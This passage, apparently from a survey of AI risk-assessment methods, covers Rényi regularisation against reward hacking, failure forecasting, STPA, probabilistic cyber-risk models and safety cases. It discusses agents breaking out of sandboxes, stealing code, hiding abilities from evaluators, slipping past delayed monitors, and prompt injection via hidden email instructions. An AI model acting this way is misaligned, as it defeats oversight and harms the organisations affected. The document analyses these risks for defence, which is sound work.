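The power $\alpha$ makes it expensive to greatly increase the probability of even a few answers. For the heavy-tailed policy in the table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 to 16.1 as the KL divergence falls towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that if reward tails shrink at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$, up to a constant factor, the average reward can exceed the original model's by at most

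$$C\left(2^{1/\theta}\,\big[D_\alpha + C_{\alpha,\theta}\big]^{1/\theta} + 2\right).$$

Here $C$ is the scale of the rewards, $C_{\alpha,\theta}$ is a constant, and a smaller $\theta$ means a heavier tail. The reward therefore can't grow without limit if the divergence is fixed. The result covers tails heavier than exponential, but not power laws such as $t^{-3}$. It also limits only the reward model's score, so it doesn't guarantee that the answers get better. For systems that generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score, the reward grows at most in proportion to $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, which is slow enough to avoid the catastrophic case.

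Another experiment used rewards made heavy-tailed by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. Stricter regularisation may explain some of this difference, because the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence and both had the same weight. A reward model also produced the final scores, and no people rated the answers.

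### Queries that change

Unlike floods, model failures can result from users looking for weak points. When one user finds a prompt that works, others copy it, so a query that was one in a million yesterday may be one in a hundred tomorrow. This violates the assumptions that queries are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. The zero-failures calculation has the same weakness, because 1,000 tests without a failure provide little evidence about kinds of queries they didn't include. An attacker can also repeat a promising query. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed, but Jones and colleagues' forecast for a whole deployment counts only one reply per query.

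They acknowledge this limit. Their experiments vary the number of queries but not the kind, and their misuse tests simulate attackers who don't adapt. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many risks, so that developers can build test sets from earlier usage or a small public trial. That is plausible for accidental failures, such as an assistant choosing a misaligned action under an unusual system prompt, but much less so for weapons instructions, where the most dangerous users are few and determined.

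Developers could instead search directly for the worst prompt, but Jones and colleagues point out that this can find failures too rare to matter and miss others by searching in the wrong place. They also propose that developers continuously update the forecast after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries, refitting the line as new data arrive, and estimating how long they can keep the model running at low risk. This would catch a gradual shift in use, but a newly published attack could spread before the data included enough of its queries.

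Even without attackers, the result depends on which queries the tester samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how likely a prompt is to make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources. It tested ten open-weight models and two frontier models, and the estimates varied substantially between models and between sets of prompts.

Model updates change the distribution too. If a developer retrains a model to refuse the ten riskiest queries in the test set, the line through those ten points no longer describes the model. Hydrologists also face change, as rainfall shifts and cities pave over fields, and they can let the parameters of the fit vary over time. But they get only one new maximum each year, while an AI developer can run a new test set through an updated model in hours. This makes the forecast fairly quick to redo for each version, if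 the developer knows what people will ask the model.

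## Hazard analysis of whole systems with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method from safety engineering for finding problems in a whole system, including the people in it, in advance. Analysts examine the commands and feedback that connect the system's parts and ask how each could go wrong. For example, an accurate forecast of rare failures may do no good if it reaches the people in charge a week after they have released the model. More testing of the model wouldn't help, because the delay is in the company.

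### Accidents in which nothing breaks

According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions that no longer cover every cause of accidents. One assumption is that an accident is a chain of failures. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates this with an exploding tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure people nearby. Engineers can interrupt the chain with thicker metal or a barrier around the tank. They can also estimate the probability of each failure and combine the estimates, for example in a fault tree. This works if the parts fail independently and behave the same way in the whole system as they do alone.

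The Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999 even though its sensors, engines and software all worked as designed. The spacecraft had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it landed, and it used sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

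In the early 2000s, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a different account of accidents, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A system must stay within constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident happens when nothing adequately enforces them. The controllers that should enforce them can be machines, pilots, managers or regulators. A broken part is one possible cause of inadequate control, so STAMP includes the older chain-of-failures model as a special case.

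Each controller acts on a process model, its picture of the state of whatever it controls, and uses feedback to keep this picture up to date. In the lander's process model, the spacecraft was on the ground.

STAMP uses the feedback loop from control theory without the mathematics. The diagrams in STPA show who can send which commands and information to whom, but they don't simulate the system or contain equations for how it responds. Analysts can therefore include a board of directors, whose behaviour no equation describes, but the analysis produces a list of ways to lose control rather than a proof that the system is safe.

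### The four steps on a training run

Suppose a company uses RL to train an agent that works with software tools. The agent runs in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. Once a day, the company saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and evaluators test it. The training team reads the evaluators' reports and can pause the run.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system won't accept. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. In this example, the loss is damage to computers outside the company, and the hazard is that training continues after the agent has become able to break out of its sandbox. The company can control whether training continues, but not how well other people protect their computers. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that training must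 not continue unless the sandbox can hold the agent.

The analysts draw the control structure with the training team above the run and an arrow pointing down for the pause command. Feedback goes up the diagram, with the evaluators receiving checkpoints from the run and sending reports to the team.

**Unsafe control actions.** For every command, the analysts consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard:

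| Way a command can be unsafe | The pause command |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The team never pauses the run, although the agent can break out |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | None for this hazard, but a needless pause would count if the company also listed lost research time as a loss |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The team pauses the run a week after the agent has become able to break out |
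| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The team resumes the run before anyone has strengthened the sandbox |

Analysts record an unsafe command even if a safeguard against it already exists, because the safeguard may not work in the worst case.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts look for reasons each unsafe command might occur. Suppose Monday's checkpoint is the first that could break out. The evaluators need three days to test it and send their report on Thursday. The team discusses such reports at its weekly meeting, so it reads this one the following Monday and pauses the run within minutes. If the agent broke out on Wednesday, the pause came five days too late, even though the evaluators were right, the decision to pause was correct, the command worked and everyone followed the procedure.

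Suppose researchers estimate that an agent that has passed the tests needs at least 48 more hours of training before it could break out. The analysts can then write a safety requirement that the run pause automatically once it has trained for 48 hours beyond the last checkpoint known to have passed. A late report would then stop the run instead of letting it continue. Because the tests take three days, the run would spend much of its time paused, which would give the company a reason to speed up the tests or build a stronger sandbox. But the requirement depends on the 48-hour estimate being sound, and STPA can't provide that estimate.

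Analysts also look for cases where the command is right and on time but doesn't work. For example, pausing might stop the training program but not a process the agent started on another machine.

### From medical software to coding agents

An early question was whether a method for aircraft and power plants would work for machine learning. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried it on three systems: a linear regression to predict sepsis in premature babies, an RL system and a text-to-image generator. They followed the handbook and noted where they had to reinterpret it. The main concepts and steps carried over with a few adaptations. They wrote these up as a guide for people with no training in system safety, and four people tried out a draft. Rismani and colleagues say the method helps analysts notice small problems that add up and trace a possible harm to someone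 who can prevent it. These conclusions come mainly from their own experience of doing the analyses.

More recent work is about losing control of frontier AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysed a company whose researchers use an agent that might try to steal the company's code. He listed six losses and 18 hazards and, for one hazard, developed detailed scenarios for four unsafe control actions. In one scenario, staff detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown because the agent is working on a high-priority project, and the security team lacks the authority to overrule the research leadership.

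Other researchers had sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for the same situation. Mylius found several factors that such a case should address more explicitly. He acknowledges that the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and that another systematic method might have found the same factors.

Analysts who know control systems may not know how AI in particular goes wrong. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, therefore wrote prompts about AI for each part of a control loop, including the controller's decisions, process model, sensors and delays. They demonstrated the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The prompts cover only a simple loop in normal operation, and don't fully cover systems that have several agents, modify their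 own training, or lack a single controller. Barrett and colleagues also leave out the problem of giving an AI the right goals, and consider it an open question whether the framework would work for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

### Three methods on one company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) compared STPA with two related methods in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They reconstructed a generic frontier AI company from public documents, assumed it had reasonable safeguards, and asked how it could lose control of its internal coding agents. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is used to look for gaps in a written plan, and they applied it to developers' safety frameworks, related reports and current law. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is used to analyse everyday variation in how people and machines work.

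| Method | Question for the analyst | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| STECA | Does the plan say who does what, and with what feedback? | A named officer can allow temporary use of a model before a full audit, but no named person can restrict its use |
| STPA | Which commands could be unsafe, and why? | The safety team shuts down an agent after it has already produced harmful output |
| FRAM | Could normal variation add up to an accident even if every control works? | The company switches to a new model while its monitoring is still adjusted to the old one |

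Using STECA, Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Public documents described access controls and monitoring in some detail, but four important responsibilities had no named owner, including the authority to pause a model and the duty to report incidents. They note that companies may well have assigned these responsibilities internally without making this public.

The STPA finding about the late shutdown has the same structure as the late evaluation report. In one scenario, the safety team recognises the danger, but the approval procedure takes too long. In another, the warning waits in a queue. These delays are based on published practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe monitoring that reviews an agent's work after the session ends, and OpenAI reported a delay of 30 minutes. By the time a warning arrives, a colleague may have added the agent's code to the company's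 software.

The team used FRAM to describe how good safeguards could wear down. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove alerts that never catch anything, and review more and more code with the same number of people. Each adjustment is sensible on its own, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster, so all the safeguards weaken together. In another pattern, an agent writes tests and documentation as well as code, and over time the company may come to judge the agent's work by standards that the agent largely wrote.

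Carlucci and colleagues dropped two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. They recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, although they ran all three in parallel and haven't tested that order. They also had to change FRAM because it normally assumes that technology behaves consistently. An AI agent's output varies about as much as a person's, but the agent works at machine speed.

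### What outsiders can't see

Engineers normally carry out STPA on a system they are building or running, so they can find out who approves what and how long it takes. Most of this information isn't public for AI companies. Carlucci and colleagues found enough in public documents to draw a plausible control structure, but they can't tell whether any of the hazards they identified exist in a real company. This lack of information is most limiting for FRAM, because it is meant for observing how people actually work, and published policies only describe how they are supposed to work.

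Leveson and Thomas reply that an analysis can begin with an incomplete control structure and use the later steps to find missing feedback and commands. They had in mind systems still in development, where the engineers then fill the gaps. An outside analyst can only ask the company to fill them, though the questions can still be useful to regulators. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies publish summary figures, such as the time from an alert to an intervention, and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. A developer can also run the analysis internally with its own records.

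### A component without a specification

In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's automatic brakes, engineers write down what the brake controller should do and then look for flaws in those instructions or in how the software carries them out. Nobody writes such instructions for a neural network, so analysts can list "the agent produces harmful code" in the table of unsafe control actions, but they can't inspect the rule that led to it when they look for the cause.

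Defenders of STPA can point out that people have no complete specification either, and STPA has always included them. An arrow from air traffic control to a pilot means the controller can give an instruction, not that the pilot will follow it. Analysts can treat an AI model the same way and put the safety requirements on the permissions, reviews and shutdown procedures around it. For instance, the requirement to pause training automatically doesn't depend on knowing how the agent would break out.

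This answer works well for designing safeguards, but it doesn't help a company judge whether the model itself is dangerous. Engineers also have much more experience with the mistakes of pilots than with those of AI agents. An agent might also deceive the people who evaluate it. STPA can include this possibility, since Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to ask how an adversary could fake or block each piece of feedback. But identifying a scenario in which the agent hides its abilities during tests doesn't give the company a way to detect it. FRAM fits this case even less, because it assumes that everyone is trying to do their job.

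### Different analysts, different hazards

Two competent teams could draw different control structures for the same company and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues accept this as a normal property of such methods and present their results as one defensible analysis among several possible ones. They argue that STPA makes the analysts' judgements visible. It links each scenario to an unsafe command, a hazard and a loss, so critics can see where they disagree. Mistakes are therefore easier to correct than omissions are to notice, because a hazard that nobody thought of does not appear in the document.

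Language models add another source of variation. Carlucci and colleagues used one to generate about 250 loss scenarios from a fairly simple control structure, checked them, and had a second instance of the model group them into 35 general types. They warn that using the model may have influenced which scenarios they considered, and that the list may be incomplete. Mylius sees the use of language models as an advantage, because STPA breaks the work into small, traceable tasks that are easier to hand to a model than an open-ended search for risks. A developer could check how much the results depend on the analyst by having two teams work separately and comparing their lists.

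### Evidence that it prevents accidents

These AI studies show that analysts can carry out STPA and that it produces plausible scenarios, but none shows that it led to fewer accidents. The best evidence from ordinary software is a pilot at Google, which Mylius describes from a published account of 2021. Two engineers spent five months working part-time on the reliability of a service. They found defects that they could probably have used to prevent at least four major incidents if they had known about them in advance. Mylius uses the pilot to answer the complaint that STPA is slow and expensive. The pilot suggests that a small team can get useful results, but it's easier to recognise the cause of an incident after it has happened, and the engineers were working inside the company on conventional software.

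Leveson and Thomas claim more broadly that in many comparisons, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They report that in some, the analysts didn't know that the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. Such blind tests are more convincing than a long list of scenarios, but these results come from the method's own developers. Researchers could run the same kind of test on AI incidents by giving analysts a description of the company as it was before the incident.

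Counting accidents would be an even better test, and a company with many coding agents could do it for small incidents such as deleted files. It can't work for catastrophic loss of control, which has never happened, according to Carlucci and colleagues.

Finding more scenarios also creates more work. A company can't fix 250 problems at once, and some fixes, like the automatic pause, take time or money. Each scenario traces back to a loss, so analysts can deal with the worst losses first. To choose between two scenarios that end in the same loss, they also need some idea of how likely each one is. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings for this reason, and leave the task to developers who have records of past incidents and of how their monitoring performs.

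## Probabilistic risk assessment and the harm from AI misuse

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. Analysts split the accident into steps, give each step a probability and combine the results. The first large-scale example was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. It estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, although no reactor of the kind it covered had ever melted down.

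### Fault trees and event trees

The engineers used two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches forwards according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree begins with a failure and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND if they must occur together to produce the failure and with OR if any one of them is enough.

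Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, and emergency cooling must then prevent a meltdown. Emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if their shared power supply fails. Each pump fails 5% of the time, so two independent pumps both fail 0.25% of the time. If the power supply fails 0.75% of the time, the fault tree gives a total of about 1%, and the event tree gives one meltdown in 100,000 years. If the building around the reactor fails to contain one meltdown in ten, radiation escapes once in a million years. The calculation also helps engineers decide what to fix: three quarters of the cooling failures come from the power supply, so a backup supply would help more than a third pump.

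Engineers can calculate the probability of a meltdown without having observed one, because they know which parts a reactor has and how they connect, and they have records of how often similar pumps and valves fail in other plants. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical PRA also assumes that analysts can identify the possible failures in advance. Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities assumes as well that the pumps fail independently. If each pump failed 5% of the time and the same maintenance error caused every failure, both would fail together 5% of the time, 20 times as often as the 0.25% that multiplication gives.

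Even for reactors, risk estimates were less certain than reported. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported probabilistic risk assessment but concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that analysts can't treat an AI model like a reactor because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour changes whenever a developer retrains it. An engineer, by contrast, can work out how reliable a power grid is from its generators, transformers and breakers. The paper compares assessing an AI model to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Researchers therefore still split an accident into steps, but the steps now lead from an AI system's abilities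 to harm in the world.

### Listing hazards by aspects of the system

Wisakanto and her co-authors work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA). In place of a parts list, they give assessors a list of aspects of an AI system, in four categories:

- Capabilities, such as planning or reasoning.
- Domain knowledge, such as knowledge of software vulnerabilities.
- Affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act.
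- Impact domains, the areas of life where harm could occur.

Each category divides into finer levels, down to individual hazards. These hazards are only examples, and assessors add others from incident databases, expert advice and catalogues of known attacks.

The assessors then take each aspect in turn, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system while holding the others fixed, and look for harms that become possible. For instance, they might consider how good a model's reasoning would have to be before it could manipulate people in sophisticated ways. They look for harm from what the system does well, what it does badly, and combinations of the two, such as skilful planning by a system that misunderstands a safety rule.

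Next, they trace how each hazard could lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. This includes ways in which harm could spread or grow as it moves through society. Finally, they choose a band for the likelihood of each scenario and another for its severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. The likelihood is

$$P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse}),$$

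where the vertical bar means "given that". Assessors record their assumptions at each step, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

The bands span orders of magnitude because there are no failure records to support narrower ones. But they don't reduce the uncertainty. If each of the three probabilities lies between 1% and 10%, their product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand.

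CARMA deliberately covers many risks in limited detail, because Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The approach takes a lot of work. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, consider it systematic but say the choice of scenarios could be overwhelming.

### Building a cyberattack from its steps

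Murray and his co-authors, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, took a narrower approach, choosing a few scenarios and estimating the risk from each in detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, each defined by an attacker, a target and a way of attacking.

The expected loss in a scenario is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. The chance of success is estimated by splitting an attack into steps, such as getting into a network or moving from one computer to another. These steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds.

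The team first estimated these factors for attackers who get no real help from AI, using police and industry data, news reports and case studies. One expert reviewed each baseline. Other experts then estimated what each factor would become if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular test problem and all easier ones. The problems come from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

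An invented example shows the arithmetic. Attackers make 200 attempts a year to hold companies' files to ransom. They get into the network in 10% of attempts, and in 20% of those cases they go on to encrypt the files, which costs the victim $5 million. The expected loss is

$$200 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 \times \$5\text{ million} = \$20\text{ million}.$$

With AI, they make 300 attempts and get in 15% of the time:

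$$300 \times 0.15 \times 0.2 \times \$5\text{ million} = \$45\text{ million}.$$

Either change alone would raise the loss to $30 million. Together they add $25 million instead of $20 million, because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate.

The four numbers in the second calculation are estimates. Suppose each has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, and is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the result has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about 2.25. The 90% range for the loss with AI is then $20 million to $101 million, and at the low end AI adds nothing. If all four estimates are off by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the loss could be as low as $9 million or as high as $228 million.

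With more factors and lopsided uncertainty, nobody can do this by hand. Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has probabilities that depend on its direct causes. Theirs has arrows from the benchmark scores to the attack steps and the other factors, and from those to the total loss. A computer draws a value for every factor from the experts' estimates, multiplies the values and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of losses. It uses only one expert's estimates in each round, so if an expert is too pessimistic about everything, those errors occur in the same rounds.

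### What the experts and the language models estimated

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert. Each estimate had a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. After the first round, the experts discussed their reasons in a workshop run by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and then gave their final estimates.

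The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because probabilities can't exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the test problems got harder. Experts should also have given wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, but the correlation between this distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert estimated that a factor would fall to a third of its baseline value with AI, apparently without considering the baseline.

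In discussion, the experts gave reasons for their disagreement. Ransomware gangs often work through affiliates, who carry out attacks with the gang's software. Some experts thought the hardest part of entering the business was being accepted as an affiliate, and that AI wouldn't change this. The gang LockBit, for example, had asked new affiliates for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others expected newcomers to work without a gang, using old ransomware code that anyone can get.

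For the remaining eight scenarios, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total loss calculated from its answers could be less than a tenth of the human figure. It also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI than for a less capable one, which is inconsistent because the more capable AI could solve all the easier problems too.

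### Estimated increases in harm

The table gives the direction of change when attackers use the best AI of October 2025, compared with no useful AI.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Higher |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft and extortion using bought passwords | Higher |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
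| Criminal group of about ten with $1 million | Flooding a company's servers with traffic | Higher |
| Criminal group of about ten with $1 million | Ransomware against a small firm | Higher |
| Criminal group of about ten with $1 million | Ransomware against a large firm | Lower |
| Leading state-level hackers | Power cut at a small utility | Higher |
| Leading state-level hackers | Power cut at a large utility | Higher |
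| Top cyber unit of a leading state | Theft of weapons designs | Lower |

Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase. The estimated losses were higher still with an AI that could solve all the test problems. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The uncertainty is especially large in the human estimates for ransomware against small firms, where more than three quarters of the simulated losses were below the mean, which depends heavily on a few very high estimates.

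The two decreases are doubtful too. The explanation in the language model's output was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But its ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline ranges. If a baseline factor is probably near 10 but could be 100, its mean is well above 10. If the language model's estimate is "between 8 and 12", the mean drops to 10, even though the most likely value hasn't changed.

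The count of seven increases out of nine is also weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the team left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make no noticeable difference. The team assumed that attackers could get around any safeguards on the AI and that defenders would not improve. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while the language model's low estimates of quantities reduce them.

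The link to the benchmarks is also rough. BountyBench doesn't rank its problems by difficulty, so the team made its own ranking with the help of language models. The best system they knew of had solved problems 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in that ranking. They treated this as equivalent to being able to solve problems 1 to 14, although the system had solved only two of those.

### A workshop on the open problems

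Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. Their paper compares SaferAI's method with a Bayesian network that Jackson and others had designed to decide whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a set limit. The network omits the details of individual attacks but includes more of the surrounding system, such as companies' defences. The paper's co-authors include developers of both methods and of CARMA's framework, so they know the difficulties well but are not independent.

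SaferAI's method can show which step of an attack matters most, but only for the attacks SaferAI has chosen. The larger network can cover attack and defence together, but it needs many more probabilities. For example, a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a separate estimate for each of the 1,024 combinations of those causes. The arrows in a standard Bayesian network also can't form a loop, so the network can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

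Many participants expected the field to need several models instead of one. If models with different assumptions agree, their results deserve more confidence, and if they disagree, researchers can find out which assumption causes the difference. Participants were also sceptical of adding detail to models while the data are poor.

Jackson and colleagues group research priorities by theme without ranking them. The priorities include benchmarks built for particular scenarios, ways to judge how much of the total risk a model covers, tests of whether language models can stand in for experts, and experiments that check part of a model. They think the most important near-term task is to set up institutions that can repeatedly build, check and revise risk models, even while many technical questions remain open.

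### Failures that nobody listed

A reactor has a finite number of parts, but people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose AI. Any scenario analysts leave out can only add to the total risk, so workshop participants suggested that many current methods give a lower bound on risk. Analysts can use a lower bound to show that a risk is too high, but not that it is low enough.

CARMA's list of aspects is a reasonable response because it makes assessors consider combinations that have never caused an incident, though it still depends on what they can imagine. SaferAI's method has more trouble with new kinds of attack. If no amateur currently attacks uranium-processing plants, the baseline number of attempts is zero, so analysts can't estimate the effect of AI by multiplying that baseline and have to guess an absolute number instead.

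### Steps that depend on each other

In the ransomware example, the calculation multiplied a 15% chance of getting in by a 20% chance of encrypting the files. Suppose half of the attempts come from skilled attackers, who succeed at the two steps 25% and 35% of the time, and half from unskilled ones, who succeed at each step 5% of the time. The averages are still 15% and 20%, but the share of attempts that succeed at both steps rises from 3% to 4.5%, which raises the expected loss from $45 million to $67.5 million.

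AI could have a similar effect, because a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. SaferAI deals with this by asking experts for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. In the example, the right answer for the second step would be 30%, because most of the attackers who get in are skilled. This works if the experts account for how attackers who get in differ from attackers overall, but a tired expert on the fortieth estimate may well give 20%, the figure for all attackers.

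Including every dependence isn't practical either. Five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45, and the evidence needed to estimate each pair's correlation mostly doesn't exist.

### Missing data

Attackers rarely publish their failures, and companies often don't disclose successful attacks, so even the baseline without AI is uncertain. It will get harder to measure as criminals use AI routinely. No data directly connect benchmark scores to the success of real attacks, so the experts have to estimate that relationship.

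Experiments could replace some of the expert judgement in these risk estimates. Researchers can give novices a hacking task with and without AI, and compare the results with the estimate for that step. If the experts expected AI to raise the success rate from 10% to 15% and the novices improved much more, the team would have reason to revise the estimate. But nobody can run such a trial with a foreign intelligence service as the attacker, or with an AI that doesn't exist yet. The overall risk estimate is even harder to check, because the AI catastrophes that worry analysts most have not happened, and so there is no record like the century of floods that insurers can use to test a flood model.

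### Rough numbers and unstated judgements

Critics can reasonably argue that these numbers look more scientific than they are. Nobody knows enough to justify a figure as precise as $45 million, and officials may remember the figure and forget the range. If the range is also too narrow, as Lewis's group found for the reactor study, even a careful reader will be misled.

Supporters reply that a company has to decide whether to release a model, and that its managers will rely on some belief about how many people would misuse it and how much damage they would do, even if they don't estimate the risk openly. Written estimates let others see and challenge that belief. Two experts who both call the risk "significant" may not notice that one expects many new ransomware gangs and the other expects existing gangs to work faster. In their general account of the method, Murray and colleagues add that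 numbers make it easier to learn from mistakes. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and reported losses stay flat, analysts have a clear reason to look for the error.

This argument is strongest when the numbers are used to compare options. Suppose one defence would halve the share of attackers who get in, and another would cut the damage from each success by 30%. The first saves more money whether the expected loss is $20 million or $101 million, so the choice doesn't depend on the number of attempts or on the other uncertain factors.

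A fixed limit on risk is harder to apply, because it requires an estimate of the total. Suppose a developer has decided not to release any model that adds more than $50 million a year in losses. The best estimate of $25 million is below that limit, but with independent errors of the size assumed earlier and a baseline known to be $20 million, the model has about a 19% chance of exceeding it.

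## Safety cases, from nuclear plants to AI training runs

A developer that has estimated a model's risk must also explain why the estimate is reliable and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies in several hazardous industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use and setting. AI researchers took up the idea in 2024. In September 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier RL training run.

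### From design rules to arguments

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Other industries mostly relied on design rules. For example, a regulator might prescribe the thickness of a pressure vessel, and an inspector would measure it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because a company could follow the rules without assessing the safety of its whole system. In 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Regulations from 1992 then required the operators of British offshore installations to write safety cases.

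Safety cases moved the burden of proof from the inspector, who had to find a violation of the design rules to fail a plant, to the company, which has to give convincing arguments that its system is safe. Until it does, the reviewer treats the system as unsafe. The company can choose its own methods, including ones no rulebook mentions, but it has to justify them. This flexibility appeals to AI researchers because rules for today's models may be out of date in a year.

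Engineers are supposed to start a safety case while designing the system and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. For example, if a reactor's operator replaces a pump with a different model, someone has to check whether the old argument still holds.

### A small example

A safety case needs a claim, a context in which the claim applies, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a law firm wants an AI assistant to sort its email. Attackers sometimes hide instructions in emails, hoping that an assistant will obey them and forward confidential documents. The firm's supplier writes five lines:

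- **Context:** The assistant reads incoming email and can forward messages without approval.
- **Claim:** It will leak confidential documents less than once in 20 years.
- **Argument:** None given.
- **Evidence:** It obeyed none of the hidden instructions in 2,000 test emails.
- **Evidence:** The firm receives about 20 such emails a year.

Both pieces of evidence may be accurate, but the supplier hasn't explained how they support the claim. The supplier could add, "Real attacks resemble the test emails, so the assistant will obey fewer than 0.15% of them, which at 20 attacks a year means less than one leak in 33 years." The 0.15% comes from a rule of thumb that puts the upper bound on the failure rate at $3/n$ after $n$ tests without a failure. A reviewer can then see that the case depends on real attacks resembling the tests. If attackers find out which assistant the firm uses and develop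 a trick that works 5% of the time, the firm should expect one leak a year.

The case also depends on context. If the firm later lets the assistant open attachments, the tests no longer cover everything it does, and the supplier has to revise the case.

Real safety cases can contain hundreds of claims, so engineers often draw them as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed at the University of York in the 1990s, rectangles stand for claims, parallelograms for steps in the argument and circles for evidence. Special symbols mark unfinished parts. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

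Safety cases are widely used, but there is little empirical evidence on whether they prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which exists partly because serious accidents are rare, although most practitioners consider the method effective.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, which became the starting point for much later work. According to the paper, a developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from doing so, or that it is trustworthy despite having the ability. For far more advanced systems, developers might defer to credible AI advisers.

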